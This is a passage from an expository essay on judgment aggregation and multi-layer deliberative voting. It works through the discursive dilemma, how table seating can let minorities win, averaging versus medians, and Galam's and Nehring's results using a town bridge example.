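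Next, suppose that any six residents at a table of ten form a winning set. Residents 1 to 6 accept *Trade*, residents 5 to 10 accept *River*, and everyone accepts the link. The table must accept *Trade* and *River*, and therefore *Build*. But only residents 5 and 6 accept *Build*, so those two must also form a winning set. Repeating the argument with other overlapping sets eventually leaves a single person whose judgments are always the group's. If the rule is also anonymous, the same must be true of every member, which is impossible when they disagree.

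### Three economists and one GDP figure

These theorems are about yes-or-no questions, but a public body often has to agree on numbers. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) extends the result to variables with many possible values. In the paper's example, three experts forecast a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its gross domestic product (GDP). All three know that GDP is the product of the other two figures.

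| | Output per worker (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| **Median** | **106** | **26** | **2,900** |
| **Average** | **103** | **30** | **about 3,016** |

Each expert's figures multiply correctly, but the medians don't. The median output per worker, 106,000 euros, times the median number of workers, 26 million, is 2,756 billion euros, while the median GDP estimate is 2,900 billion. The panel's official forecast would therefore be inconsistent by 144 billion euros. Averages don't multiply correctly either. The average output per worker times the average number of workers is 3,090 billion euros, about 74 billion more than the average GDP estimate.

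Dietrich and List's first theorem shows that no other method can avoid such errors in every case while meeting six conditions. The conditions include handling every combination of consistent estimates, always producing a consistent result, treating the members equally, and independence, which means determining each variable from the estimates of that variable alone.

The fifth condition, pairwise neutrality, applies when a group splits into two camps and everyone in a camp holds the same complete set of estimates. If a camp would win with one set, it must also win when the two camps exchange sets. The veto rule fails this condition because a single resident wins by rejecting everything but loses by accepting everything. The sixth condition, reinforcement monotonicity, requires the result to stay the same when a member switches to it. Averaging fails this condition. If five people estimate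 10 and five estimate 20, the average is 15, but when one person moves from 10 to 15 to agree with the group, the average rises to 15.5.

The theorem applies whenever the agenda has three or more variables whose values can be inconsistent together but consistent once any one is dropped. This covers most cases where one quantity depends on two others, such as a total bus subsidy that equals the number of passengers times the subsidy per passenger. It applies even if the experts disagree about the formula, because the model can treat the choice of formula as another variable. So although estimates give a deliberating public more informative answers than votes do, they don't remove the dilemma.

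### What a public could give up

The condition that allows any consistent profile looks hard to drop, because a town cannot tell residents which consistent combinations of views they may hold. But deliberation might bring their opinions into a pattern that gives consistent results. For the bridge, majority voting avoids inconsistency if nobody accepts *Trade* while rejecting *Build*, because a majority for *Trade* and a majority against *Build* would have to share at least one person who holds both views.

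Another safe pattern is unidimensional alignment, in which the residents can be lined up so that, for every proposition, all who accept it are on one side of all who reject it. If the number of residents is odd, the majority agrees with the middle resident on every question. That resident is consistent, so the majority is consistent too. The three economists come close to the equivalent pattern for numbers. In the order 1, 3, 2, their employment estimates rise and their productivity estimates fall, but their GDP estimates fall and then rise.

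A town that relies on such patterns has no guarantee that its collective judgments will be consistent. List and Pettit cite Cass Sunstein's work on group polarisation as a reason to doubt that discussion brings people's views together. In theory, a large enough group could avoid contradictions. Dietrich and List prove that if people judge independently, and each is more likely than not to avoid overestimating and likewise to avoid underestimating, then the median on every variable is almost certain to be correct in a large enough group. Correct figures are consistent with each other, so the medians would be too. But they call these assumptions very unrealistic, and deliberation makes independence even less likely, because its purpose is for people to hear the same arguments.

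Pauly and van Hees proved that if a rule gives up anonymity but keeps the other three of List and Pettit's conditions, it must be a dictatorship. List and Pettit suggest a milder arrangement, in which an official steps in only when the votes contradict each other and members can appeal. This arrangement drops both anonymity and the requirement to apply the same test to every proposition. It would keep the town's judgments consistent, but the official would choose which majority to overrule on the questions that divide residents most.

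The town could instead leave some questions open, which suits a statement of common ground because it doesn't have to settle everything. But if the town must still accept whatever follows from its other positions, and the agenda is of the kind that leads to dictatorship, only "oligarchies" satisfy both independence and the unanimity condition. In an oligarchy, the group accepts exactly what a fixed set of people all accept. Anonymity requires that set to include everyone, so any one resident can block any position. Leaving *Build* open also isn't entirely neutral, because the bridge stays unbuilt.

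Tolerating the contradiction is reasonable for an opinion poll, which can truthfully report that most residents accept *Trade*, most accept *River* and most reject *Build*, because it only describes residents' views. But a town that adopts all three as its official position cannot explain to residents why it refuses to build a bridge that meets both of its conditions.

That leaves independence, which List regards as the most promising condition to relax. Dietrich and List ask why a panel's judgment on GDP should ignore what its members think about productivity and employment, which bear on it. The same could be said of *Build*. Without independence, the town can use a procedure such as the premise-based one, although residents may then be able to get their way by misreporting their views. The town will also have to overrule some majority, as in the committee of three, where every consistent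 outcome goes against at least one majority of two to one. For a public that has to act and explain itself, relaxing independence is probably the most acceptable choice, because the town can say openly which majority it overruled and why.

### The theorem at every layer

The proof requires members only to submit complete and consistent judgment sets. A table's official positions can meet this requirement, just as a resident's opinions can. In the thousand-person scheme, the theorem applies to each of the 100 tables, each of the ten clusters and the final round, so a contradiction can arise in 111 places.

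Suppose all ten tables in a cluster have consistent positions on the bridge. Four accept *Trade*, *River* and *Build*, three accept only *Trade*, and three accept only *River*. If the cluster takes a majority vote among its tables on each claim, *Trade* and *River* pass with seven votes each, and *Build* loses by six votes to four. The cluster's position is then inconsistent even though every table's position is consistent, so a procedure that repairs contradictions at the tables has to repair them again in the layers above.

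## How layers make the result depend on who sits with whom

A layered vote can go wrong even when there is only one proposition and no contradiction is possible. Suppose nine residents vote on whether the library should open on Sundays. They sit at three tables of three, each table takes a majority vote, and the library opens if most of the tables are in favour. Four of the nine want Sunday opening, and whether they get it depends on where they sit:

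| | Supporters at table 1 | Supporters at table 2 | Supporters at table 3 | Tables in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First seating | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | opens |
| Second seating | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | stays shut |

If all nine voted together, the proposal would lose by five votes to four. With the first seating, it wins by two tables to one. In the second seating, one supporter from table 2 has swapped places with one opponent from table 3, and the proposal loses by two tables to one even though nobody has changed their mind.

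The supporters win because they carry two tables by one vote each and have no votes at the third, where their opponents have three votes and need only two. Kao and Couzin (2019) describe this as silencing in *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy*, a study of how animal groups decide. Each subgroup passes on only its majority opinion, so its minority has no influence on the layers above.

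More layers allow smaller minorities to win. In the thousand-person scheme, every group has ten members, so a proposal needs six votes to pass at each level. It can pass in the town with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six clusters, which is 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 people, even if the other 784 are opposed. Blocking a proposal takes even fewer people. Five opponents at a table can force a tie, which leaves the table without a position. Five such tables leave a cluster without a position, and five such clusters do the same to the town. So 125 residents could stop a proposal that the other 875 support.

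These figures assume that each group decides by majority and passes on only a yes or no. An AI mediator doesn't have to work this way. A table's statement could report that six members want Sunday opening and four do not. But if it gives only the conclusion that the library should open on Sundays, the next layer learns no more than it would from a yes.

The size of the smallest winning minority depends on how the organisers divide people up. *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems* (Böttcher and Kernell, 2021) gives the example of 81 voters, where a single vote takes 41 to win. With three groups of 27 or 27 groups of three, 28 are enough, and with nine groups of nine, 25 are enough. The paper proves that a minority needs the fewest votes when the groups in every layer are the same size. Its model uses odd-sized groups, but the scheme's ten clusters of ten tables of ten people follow the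 same pattern. As the groups get larger, the smallest winning share falls towards a quarter of the voters with two layers and an eighth with three.

Federal countries have the same difficulty. In an example from Nermuth, fifteen citizens live in five states of three. In three of the states, two citizens support a constitutional amendment and one opposes it. In the other two states, everyone opposes it. The amendment passes by three states to two, though it would lose a national referendum by nine votes to six. (The figures are those of Ostrogorski's paradox, with citizens in place of a voter's opinions on separate issues.) If new borders put the same fifteen people into three states of five, with two supporters in each, the amendment would lose in every state.

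### Why a different voting rule doesn't help

Nermuth proved that almost any other rule has the same defect as majority voting. His theorem covers procedures in which every group, at the tables and above, uses a rule that satisfies unanimity, monotonicity (more support never hurts) and anonymity among the group's own members.

Even if the tables are allowed to differ in size and use different rules, the overall result is independent of the seating only if the rules are what Nermuth calls degenerate. For a yes-or-no question, this means that either a single no anywhere in the town defeats the proposal, or a single yes anywhere carries it.

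The proof for yes-or-no questions is short and works by swapping two people between tables. With only two answers, any rule that meets the three conditions is a quota rule, meaning yes wins if it gets at least a set number of votes. Anonymity means that only the number of yes votes matters, and monotonicity means that if some number is enough, any larger number is too. Unanimity puts the quota between one vote and the whole group.

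Suppose there are at least two tables and swapping people never changes the overall result. Let A and B be any two tables, where B has at least two members. Suppose A has exactly as many supporters as its quota requires, so A's result is yes but would become no if it lost one. If a supporter at A swaps places with an opponent at B, A's result changes to no and B gains a supporter.

- If B's quota is two or more, B can start far enough below it to say no both before and after the swap. Only A has then switched. That would change the overall result whenever the remaining tables left A with the deciding vote. They can always do so unless the top layer requires every table to say yes, in which case B's no has already defeated the proposal.
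- If B's quota is smaller than its membership, B can start at its quota and say yes both before and after. Again only A has switched. A can have the deciding vote unless the top layer accepts the proposal as soon as one table does, in which case B's yes has already carried it.

The top layer cannot both require approval from every table and accept approval from just one. B's quota therefore cannot be at least two but short of unanimity, since the top layer would then have to do both. So either B and the top layer both require unanimity, or both accept a proposal with a single yes. The same holds for any table with two or more members, and all the tables share one top layer, so they must all follow the same rule.

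In the library vote, the supporter who moves from table 2 to table 3 makes this kind of swap. Table 2, which had the deciding vote, switches to no, while table 3 votes no both before and after the move.

The theorem fails without monotonicity. Nermuth describes a rule under which a group with an odd number of members votes yes when an odd number of them do. If an odd number of such groups then apply the rule to their own answers, the result is the same for every seating. The four library supporters would always lose, since four is even. But three supporters would win, so gaining a fourth would make them lose, which no town would accept.

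Degenerate rules are more useful when a group can abstain. Nermuth's theorem also covers answers ordered from "for" through "abstain" to "against", and under one of the degenerate rules for these answers, the group abstains unless everybody agrees. If every table passed on only what all its members accept, and every cluster did the same with its tables, the final statement would contain exactly the propositions that all 1,000 residents accept, wherever they sat. That is a strong guarantee for a statement of common ground, but it also lets any resident remove any sentence, which would probably produce the bland and nearly empty statement that Tessler and colleagues worry about.

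### Averages survive the layers and medians don't

The theorem applies when answers come from a fixed, ordered list. Nermuth notes that quantities often escape it, because a group can average them at every stage. Suppose the nine residents now say how many hours the library should open on Sundays:

| | Table 1 | Table 2 | Table 3 | Layered result | All nine at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposals** | 1, 2, 9 | 1, 2, 9 | 8, 9, 9 | | |
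| **Average** | 4 | 4 | 8.7 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| **Median** | 2 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 8 |

The two averages agree because the tables are equal in size. Averaging the three table averages means dividing each table's total by three, adding the results and dividing by three again, which is the same as dividing the grand total by nine. If the tables differed in size, the town would have to weight each average by the number of people at that table. A count of yes votes is a quantity too, so passing vote counts upward also avoids the problem.

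The layered median is two hours, far below the single-stage median of eight. Dietrich and List defend the median on democratic grounds, because with an odd number of people it is the only value that one majority considers not too high and another considers not too low. The layered median lacks this property here, because five of the nine residents want at least eight hours and consider two far too low.

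The cause is the same as in the vote on whether to open at all. A median of two hours or less means that a majority wants two hours or less. Four residents do, two at table 1, two at table 2 and none at table 3. Taking a median is equivalent to holding a majority vote at each possible cut-off, and layers can distort each of those votes.

Averages, however, are easier to manipulate than medians. As Dietrich and List explain, anyone who thinks the average is too low can raise it by exaggerating. If one of the residents who wants nine hours wrote 24 instead, the average would rise from 5.6 to 7.2 hours, while the single-stage median would stay at eight. Averages also need a proper numerical scale, so ratings such as "good", "fair" and "poor" have a median but no average.

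Rounding at each stage brings the problem back even for averages. Nermuth compares two students who each take four exams in five subjects, with marks from 1 (the best) to 5. The university averages and rounds the marks in each subject, then averages and rounds the five subject grades. The man has six 1s, ten 2s and four 3s. The woman has much better marks, with thirteen 1s, five 2s and two 3s, yet he finishes with a 1 and she with a 2. Three of his subject averages are 1.5, which the university rounds in the student's favour to 1, while three of hers are 1.75, which become 2. If the university instead took a single average of all twenty marks, their final grades would be reversed. A scheme that asked each table to rate a plan from 1 to 5 would have the same fault, however carefully the residents chose their own ratings.

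### Seating people at random

Nermuth's theorem shows that some seatings give different results, but not how often. Organisers can make the worst seatings unlikely by drawing places at random. There are 126 ways to choose four of the nine library seats for the supporters, and the supporters win in 27 of them, so a random draw lets this minority win about 21% of the time.

For large populations, Galam (2005), in *Stability of leadership in bottom-up hierarchical organizations*, works out what happens from layer to layer. If a share *p* of the population supports a proposal, a random table of three accepts it when all three members are supporters, which has probability *p*³, or when exactly two are, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). Together these make 3*p*² − 2*p*³. The same formula, applied to the new share, gives the level of support in the next layer:

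| Layers of voting | Share in favour, starting from 45% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45% |
| 1 | 42.5% |
| 2 | 38.9% |
| 3 | 33.6% |
| 4 | 26.3% |
| 5 | 17.1% |
| 6 | 7.7% |
| 7 | 1.7% |
| 8 | 0.1% |

An opinion with 55% support grows in the same way that this one shrinks. Random seating in odd-sized groups therefore favours the larger side, and more layers make that side more likely to win. This is somewhat reassuring, because the 216 residents would need extraordinary luck to land in the right seats.

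The same process makes the upper layers look much more united than the people below them. In a population split 55 to 45, more than 92% of the groups are on one side after six layers. Galam suggests that this helps explain why leaders can miss strong discontent at the bottom of an organisation, since the levels just beneath them report almost none. The effect is faster in the thousand-person scheme, where the groups are larger. If 20% of residents hold a view, a random table of ten has less than a 1% chance of including the six supporters needed to adopt it, so the view would probably disappear in the first round.

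### What happens to ties

Groups with an even number of members can tie, and the tie rule strongly affects the result. Galam considers groups of four where a tie goes to whoever is already in power. A challenger now needs at least three votes, so support of *p* becomes *p*⁴ + 4*p*³(1 − *p*) in the next layer. The challenger's threshold is the level at which support neither grows nor shrinks. Setting the formula equal to *p* and removing the solutions at 0 and 1 leaves 3*p*² − *p* − 1 = 0, which gives *p* = (1 + √13)/6, or about 77%.

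Below that level, each layer reduces the challenger's support. A challenger who starts with 70% has about 57% after two layers, 20% after four and practically nothing after six. The incumbent can therefore stay in power with the support of less than a quarter of the members, even though every vote follows the seemingly reasonable rule that change requires a majority. The threshold falls to 65% for groups of six and gets closer to 50% as groups grow.

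Tables of ten have the same bias if a proposal needs six votes to pass. Galam's method puts their threshold at about 58%. Suppose 55% of a large population supports a proposal and the organisers fill the thousand seats at random. A table then has a 50% chance of accepting it, a cluster 39%, and the town 15%. The rest of the time the town almost always takes no position, because the opponents don't reach six out of ten either. In a single vote of 1,000 people, the proposal would be almost certain to pass.

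With groups of nine in all three layers (729 people), the chance of passing rises from 15% to 97%. So if the tables decide by majority vote, giving them an odd number of members is an easy improvement. The result still depends on who sits with whom, however, and one absence at a table of nine makes a tie possible again.

### When the seating isn't random

Galam's calculations assume that nobody can choose their seat. In *Geometric Vulnerability of Democratic Institutions Against Lobbying*, Galam (2017) examines what a small group could do if it placed its members deliberately. With groups of three, two people can decide one group's vote, four can decide the vote of a group of groups, and so on. After ten layers, 1,024 people in the right seats, less than 2% of the membership, can control a hierarchy of 59,049. Galam argues that nobody can currently detect such a plan while it is under way,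 because the lobbyists look like ordinary members and every vote is valid.

Lobbyists have less leverage with three layers than with ten, but they would still need only 216 of the 1,000 residents. Organisers would make the plan easier by letting people choose their tables or bring their friends. Assigning tables at random after registration closes would defeat most attempts.

Seating can also favour one side even when nobody intends it. Organisers often group people by language or by the evenings when they are free, and neighbours may want to sit together. If the people who live near the river all sit at a few tables, they will win those tables by large margins and have no votes anywhere else. Spreading them evenly would let them influence more tables but might leave them a minority at every one. Tessler and colleagues don't say how residents would be assigned to tables, although in a layered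 vote this matters almost as much as the voting rule.

### Whether the result is right

The objection to letting 216 residents decide for the town is that most people reject their decision. A layered vote might still be right about propositions that can be tested against the facts, as *River* could be by a survey of the riverbed. If 216 residents carry *River* and the bridge is harmless, the town's conclusion is correct. That is a good reason to build the bridge, even though 784 residents still don't accept the conclusion.

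The standard for accuracy is how well the same people would do in a single stage. Dietrich and List start with the statistician Francis Galton, who collected about 800 guesses of an ox's weight at an English fair. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. They prove that the median is almost certain to be correct in a large enough group of independent, competent people, which generalises Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem for yes-or-no votes. Their theorem also assumes equal skill, but they think this assumption is easy to drop, since adequate skill on average still leads to near certainty in very large groups.

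Böttcher and Kernell proved that if voters are independent, equally competent and right more than half the time, a single majority vote is more likely to be correct than a layered vote with the same voters. (If they are right less than half the time, the layered vote does better because it amplifies their mistakes less.) The loss in accuracy from layering can be small. If nine people are each right 60% of the time, a single vote is right 73.3% of the time, and a layered vote with three tables of three is right 71.6% of the time.

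Kao and Couzin express the loss as an "effective group size", the number of people who would be equally accurate if they voted together. The nine people at three tables do only slightly better than seven people in a single vote. The loss is greater with more people. If 729 people are each right 51% of the time, a single vote is right about 71% of the time. Dividing them into groups of nine in three layers lowers this to 65%, which is as accurate as a single vote by about 350 people, roughly half as many.

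The arrangement that lets the smallest minority win is also the least accurate one for independent voters. Simulations by Kao and Couzin suggested that two-layer voting does worst when the number of groups is close to the number of people in each, and Böttcher and Kernell proved this for large groups and extended it to more layers. But finding a better arrangement isn't worth much effort, because Kao and Couzin found that changing the number of groups made much less difference than having groups at all.

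### When layers are more accurate

Layers can help when voters aren't independent. In a model by Kao and Couzin, 51 individuals choose between two options. Each has a private clue that is right 65% of the time, and all share another that is right only half the time. Each follows the private clue with 60% probability and the shared one otherwise. In a single vote of all 51, those who follow the shared clue form a bloc that nearly always decides the result, so the group is right only about 53% of the time. Small groups do better because they sometimes happen to include too few followers of the shared clue to decide the result. Groups of five do best and are right about 62% of the time.

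Dividing the 51 into subgroups makes them behave more like a small group. The best division has six individuals and one subgroup of 45, and raises accuracy to about 58%, but no town could defend giving one resident the same weight as 45 others. Five individuals picked at random and voting together would do even better. With subgroups of equal size, the best number of groups was usually close to the number of members in each, which is the arrangement that does worst when people judge independently. A town would benefit from asking whether its residents all get their facts from the same source, such as one misleading briefing paper, because correcting the paper would help more than changing the groups.

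Uneven turnout can give layers another advantage. Böttcher and Kernell consider two well-informed groups in which only three people vote and one badly informed group in which five vote. Suppose the well-informed voters are right 90% of the time and the others 10% of the time. In a single vote of all eleven, the correct side wins about 68% of the time. In a layered vote it wins about 95% of the time, because each group has one vote however many of its members turn up, and two of the three groups are nearly always right. This advantage depends on knowledgeable people being more likely to abstain. If abstention is unrelated to knowledge, the single vote is still better, and if the badly informed groups have low turnout, layers would give them more weight than their share of the voters.

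All of these models count votes. *The epistemic advantages of representative deliberation* (2026), by Berger, Singer and colleagues, simulates an exchange of arguments instead. There are 500 reasons for and against a proposition, each with a strength, and the correct side is the one whose reasons have the greater total strength. Each of 169 simulated people starts with seven of the reasons. In the undivided version, everyone hears every reason anyone shares. In the layered version, people first share reasons in 13 cells of 13 people. Each cell then gets a simulated representative, who holds seven reasons drawn from the strongest its members hold, and the 13 representatives continue the discussion.

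When people could remember everything, the layered version did about 4% better in five-step discussions, because picking out strong reasons saved time. The undivided group was 4.6% better by 100 steps and 6.3% better by 1,000, because it had heard the weaker reasons that the representatives never received. If a few very strong reasons decided the question, the layered version kept its lead for longer.

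The result changed when Berger and colleagues simulated people who could hold only seven reasons and preferred to forget those that went against their current view. Both the cells and the undivided group then usually stopped changing their minds within ten steps. Creating representatives mixed the surviving reasons and restarted the discussion, so the layered version was still about 3% more accurate after 1,000 steps.

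These simulated people never lie, misunderstand each other or disagree about how strong a reason is, so the percentages are weak evidence about a real town. The more useful finding is about passing reasons between layers. Each cell in the simulation sends up its best reasons, including reasons against the majority's view. If a group sends up only its verdict, the next layer has no reasons it could use to reopen the question.

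## Collective conclusions that no member or subgroup accepts

A layered vote can pass a proposal that only 216 of 1,000 residents support. Still, any proposal that passes has at least one supporter, as long as the vote is about a single proposition and every group respects the unanimity condition.

Suppose everyone at a table accepts "not *River*". The unanimity condition requires the table to accept it too, so a consistent table can accept *River* only if at least one person sitting there does. The same is true of a cluster and its tables, and of the town and its clusters. If the town accepts *River*, then some cluster accepts it, some table in that cluster accepts it, and some resident at that table accepts it. More layers only make this chain longer. (A group may also have no position, for example after a tie. The argument then needs the further assumption that a group never accepts a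 proposition that none of its members accept, which is true of majority voting.)

This limit applies to each proposition separately. If the town accepts *Trade* and *River*, somebody accepts *Trade* and somebody accepts *River*, but they may be different people. A group can therefore adopt a combination of judgments that no member accepts as a whole, or draw a conclusion from it that every member rejects.

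### A bridge that nobody wants

Suppose the town adds a third condition for its bridge, *Afford*, which is that the town can pay for it. The town will build if, and only if, *Trade*, *River* and *Afford* all hold. It uses a premise-based procedure, which means that it votes on the reasons and derives the conclusion from the results. Nine residents sit at three tables, and the three people at each table agree with each other completely:

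| | Trade | River | Afford | Build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, all three residents | accept | accept | reject | reject |
| Table 2, all three residents | accept | reject | accept | reject |
| Table 3, all three residents | reject | accept | accept | reject |
| **Tables accepting** | **2 of 3** | **2 of 3** | **2 of 3** | **0 of 3** |
| **Premise-based result** | **accept** | **accept** | **accept** | **accept** |

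The town builds the bridge, although all nine residents and all three tables think it shouldn't. The limit on single propositions doesn't prevent this, because the town never votes on *Build*.

The town would still build without layers, because each condition would pass by six votes to three if the nine residents voted together. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, describes the same pattern on a panel of three judges, who must award damages if the defendant had a duty of care, was negligent and caused the harm. Each judge rejects a different point, so all three would refuse damages, but the panel accepts every point by two votes to one. In List and Pettit's version, workers give up a pay rise that they all want to keep.

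Under majority voting, a group can reach a conclusion that no member accepts only if the conclusion depends on at least three conditions. Any two majorities share a member, who accepts the conclusion if there are only two conditions, but three majorities may have no member in common. Nehring points out that with *K* necessary conditions, a group can avoid the problem by requiring more than a share of 1 − 1/*K* for each, which is more than two thirds for three conditions. Fewer than a third of the members then reject each condition, so those who reject at least one cannot make up the whole group, and at least one member must accept all three.

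This protection also works in layers if every group uses the same threshold. If the town accepts all three conditions, some cluster must accept all three, and so must some table in that cluster and some resident at that table. But the threshold rises quickly as conditions are added. With ten conditions it is more than nine tenths, so a single objector at a table of ten could keep that table from accepting a condition.

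In a large town, somebody will probably accept all the conditions, so near-unanimous rejection of the bridge is much easier to produce than unanimous rejection. Suppose 60% of residents accept each condition, and their opinions on different conditions are unrelated. About 22% of residents then accept all the conditions if there are three, 8% if there are five, and 0.6% if there are ten. With ten conditions, a premise-based vote in a town of 1,000 would approve a bridge that about six people want.

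### Losing on every condition and building anyway

Layers can produce a bridge that nobody wants even when most residents reject every condition for it. Suppose the nine residents hold these opinions instead:

| | Trade | River | Afford | Build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables 1 and 2, first resident | accept | accept | reject | reject |
| Tables 1 and 2, second resident | reject | accept | accept | reject |
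| Tables 1 and 2, third resident | accept | reject | accept | reject |
| Table 3, all three residents | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| **Residents accepting** | **4 of 9** | **4 of 9** | **4 of 9** | **0 of 9** |
| **Tables officially accepting** | **2 of 3** | **2 of 3** | **2 of 3** | **2 of 3** |

At tables 1 and 2, each condition passes by two votes to one, so the table derives *Build*. Table 3 rejects everything. In the next layer, each condition passes by two tables to one, so the town builds. In a single vote of all nine residents, each condition would fail by five votes to four, and the town would not build.

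Each condition passes the way Sunday opening did at the library, with only four of nine people in favor, because those four are placed in groups where their votes are enough to win. The conclusion derived from the three conditions is then adopted even though nobody supports it.

This error is also harder to notice. When the people at each table agreed with each other, anyone who asked the three tables about the bridge would have found that all of them opposed it. Here, two of the three tables officially support it, so the decision appears to have majority support. An official would have to ask the residents individually to discover that none of them supports the bridge.

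The scheme with 1,000 residents can produce the same result on a larger scale. A table of ten will accept all three conditions if nine of its members each accept two, divided so that every condition gets six votes. Thirty-six such tables, six in each of six clusters, are enough to decide the town's vote. They contain 324 people who accept two conditions each. Even if the other 676 residents reject all three, the town will build a bridge that no resident wants.

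### A package that everyone mostly rejects

Derived conclusions aren't the only way around the limit. A town can also vote on several unrelated projects and end up with a package that every resident dislikes on balance. Take nine projects and the same three tables of three. Each project loses at one table by three votes to none and wins at the other two by two votes to one, and the person who votes against it at those two tables changes from project to project:

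| Resident | Projects 1–3 | Projects 4–6 | Projects 7–9 | Results the resident agrees with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, seat 1 | no, no, no | no, yes, yes | no, yes, yes | 4 of 9 |
| Table 1, seat 2 | no, no, no | yes, no, yes | yes, no, yes | 4 of 9 |
| Table 1, seat 3 | no, no, no | yes, yes, no | yes, yes, no | 4 of 9 |
| Table 2, seat 1 | no, yes, yes | no, no, no | no, yes, yes | 4 of 9 |
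| Table 2, seat 2 | yes, no, yes | no, no, no | yes, no, yes | 4 of 9 |
| Table 2, seat 3 | yes, yes, no | no, no, no | yes, yes, no | 4 of 9 |
| Table 3, seat 1 | no, yes, yes | no, yes, yes | no, no, no | 4 of 9 |
| Table 3, seat 2 | yes, no, yes | yes, no, yes | no, no, no | 4 of 9 |
| Table 3, seat 3 | yes, yes, no | yes, yes, no | no, no, no | 4 of 9 |
| **Result** | **yes, yes, yes** | **yes, yes, yes** | **yes, yes, yes** | |

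All nine projects pass by two tables to one, and every resident disagrees with five of the nine results.

A single-stage majority vote can leave most people disagreeing with most of the results, as Anscombe's paradox shows, but never everyone. When all nine residents vote together, at least five of them agree with the result on each project. Over nine projects, at least 45 of the 81 individual opinions match the results. That is an average of at least five per resident, so at least one resident must agree with five or more results. In the layered vote, only four residents support each winning project. That makes 36 matches, and the seating divides them equally, so each resident agrees with only four of the nine results.

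The tables' official positions are again misleading. Each of the three tables accepts six of the nine projects, so all three would accept the package on balance, even though all nine residents would reject it.

More layers increase the possible disagreement. With 1,000 residents and 216 supporters for each project, organisers who rotated the supporters' seats in the same way could pass 125 projects and leave every resident opposed to 98 of them. Opinions would fall into such a pattern only by an extraordinary coincidence. Still, a town that decides many small questions in layers can't assume the losses will even out and leave most people satisfied.

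### When only a dictator can avoid the conflict

Higher thresholds protect a group whose decision depends on a list of necessary conditions, but many decisions don't have that form. Suppose the town will build the bridge if it has at least two of four benefits: trade, jobs, faster ambulances and better flood defences. Nehring proved that if the town votes separately on each benefit, only a dictatorship can guarantee that the town reaches the residents' conclusion whenever they all agree on it.

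The difficulty is easiest to see with three residents and a rule that treats them equally. Suppose all three accept one of the four benefits, and each also accepts a different one of the other three. Each resident then counts two benefits and wants the bridge. To build it, the group must accept at least one of the three benefits that have only one vote each. The same argument applies to any three benefits, so at most two can require more than one vote, and at least two of the four must pass on a single vote.

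Suppose these two are trade and jobs, and that one resident accepts only trade, another accepts only jobs, and the third accepts nothing. Nobody accepts two benefits, so nobody wants the bridge. But trade and jobs both pass, so the town builds it. A rule lenient enough to build the bridge whenever all the residents want it will also build it in some cases where they all oppose it.

Nehring's theorem assumes that the rule for each condition respects unanimity, that extra support never counts against a condition, and that accepting another condition never turns a yes to the project into a no. If the decision depends on five or more conditions, and none is necessary or sufficient on its own, every rule except dictatorship contradicts a unanimous conclusion for some combination of opinions. There are a few exceptions with fewer conditions. For example, if the town builds when at least two of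 three conditions hold, majority voting never contradicts a unanimous conclusion, because when majorities accept two conditions, at least one person accepts both and so wants to build.

The theorem's test removes, one at a time, any conditions that are necessary or sufficient by themselves. If none remain, suitable thresholds can prevent the conflict without giving anyone a veto. But suppose the town will build only if it can afford the bridge and at least two of the four benefits are real. Removing the affordability condition leaves the two-of-four requirement, so any rule that avoids the conflict must let a single resident decide at least one of the conditions.

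Dividing the questions among specialists has the same defect, even for simple decisions. Nehring discusses an example by Dietrich and List that could describe a town where a table of economists decides *Trade* and a table of ecologists decides *River*. Each table accepts its own condition and rejects the other, so everyone would refuse to build the bridge. It goes ahead anyway because each table approves the condition assigned to it. Nehring proved that this can happen whenever two separate sets of people each have the power to settle a different condition. Organisers of a layered process might well divide a complicated agenda by topic to save time, which would create this risk.

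### The case for following the reasons

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, defends groups that reach conclusions all their members reject. He starts with any group that pursues a purpose over time, such as the political party whose votes on tax and defence limited what it could later decide about other spending. If the group ignores its earlier judgments, its actions will work against each other, and neither its members nor outsiders will trust it to pursue its purpose. Pettit concludes that such a group must "collectivize reason", meaning it must keep its own judgments consistent even when this requires going against its members. He accepts that a chair may have to announce the group's intention when no member shares it.

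Pettit also argues that people are less exposed to arbitrary government if they can contest its decisions, and that to do this they need to know the reasons for them. A resident who opposes the bridge can hire an engineer to challenge *River*. But if the town refused to build while maintaining that the bridge met all three conditions, a resident who wanted it would have nothing to challenge. The refusal would depend on how few people accepted all three conditions, which Pettit argues is no reason for or against a bridge.

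These are good arguments for consistency, but they don't require a group to accept every conclusion that its premises support. Pettit allows a group to keep the members' conclusion and revise one of the premises. He discusses three judges who must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. As with the workers' time clock, only one judge accepts each ground, so a strictly premise-based court would refuse a retrial that two of the three think the law requires. If there were a third possible ground and each judge accepted a different one, the court would refuse a retrial that all three thought it had to grant.

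Pettit agrees that refusing a retrial would be implausible. He suggests that the court could revise one of its votes on the grounds, treat "there was inadmissible evidence or a forced confession" as a single proposition, or dismiss a ground only if all the judges reject it. Each would produce a retrial and a consistent judgment. The nine residents could likewise be consistent by giving up *Trade*, *River* or *Afford*, so his defence of consistency gives them no reason to build a bridge they all oppose.

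They would then need a way to choose which one. Nehring considers a "maxmin" rule, which picks the consistent set of judgments whose least popular judgment has the most support. This rule never contradicts a unanimous conclusion. A set that did would contain a judgment with no supporters, so it would rank below any member's own set, in which every judgment has at least that member's support.

The drawback is that opinions about one condition can change the result on another. In Nehring's example, seven judges must award damages if the defendant had a duty of care and was negligent. At first the court finds negligence but no duty, each by four votes to three. Two judges then decide that there was a duty, so the vote on duty becomes five to two in favour. Five of the seven still oppose damages, so the court can't accept both conditions. It drops the finding of negligence because that has the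 smallest majority, even though no judge has changed their mind about it. Nehring thinks such a finding looks like an excuse for a decision that the court had already made. The same complaint would apply to a town that changed its official view of the river because residents had reconsidered the trade forecast.

### Who stands behind the decision

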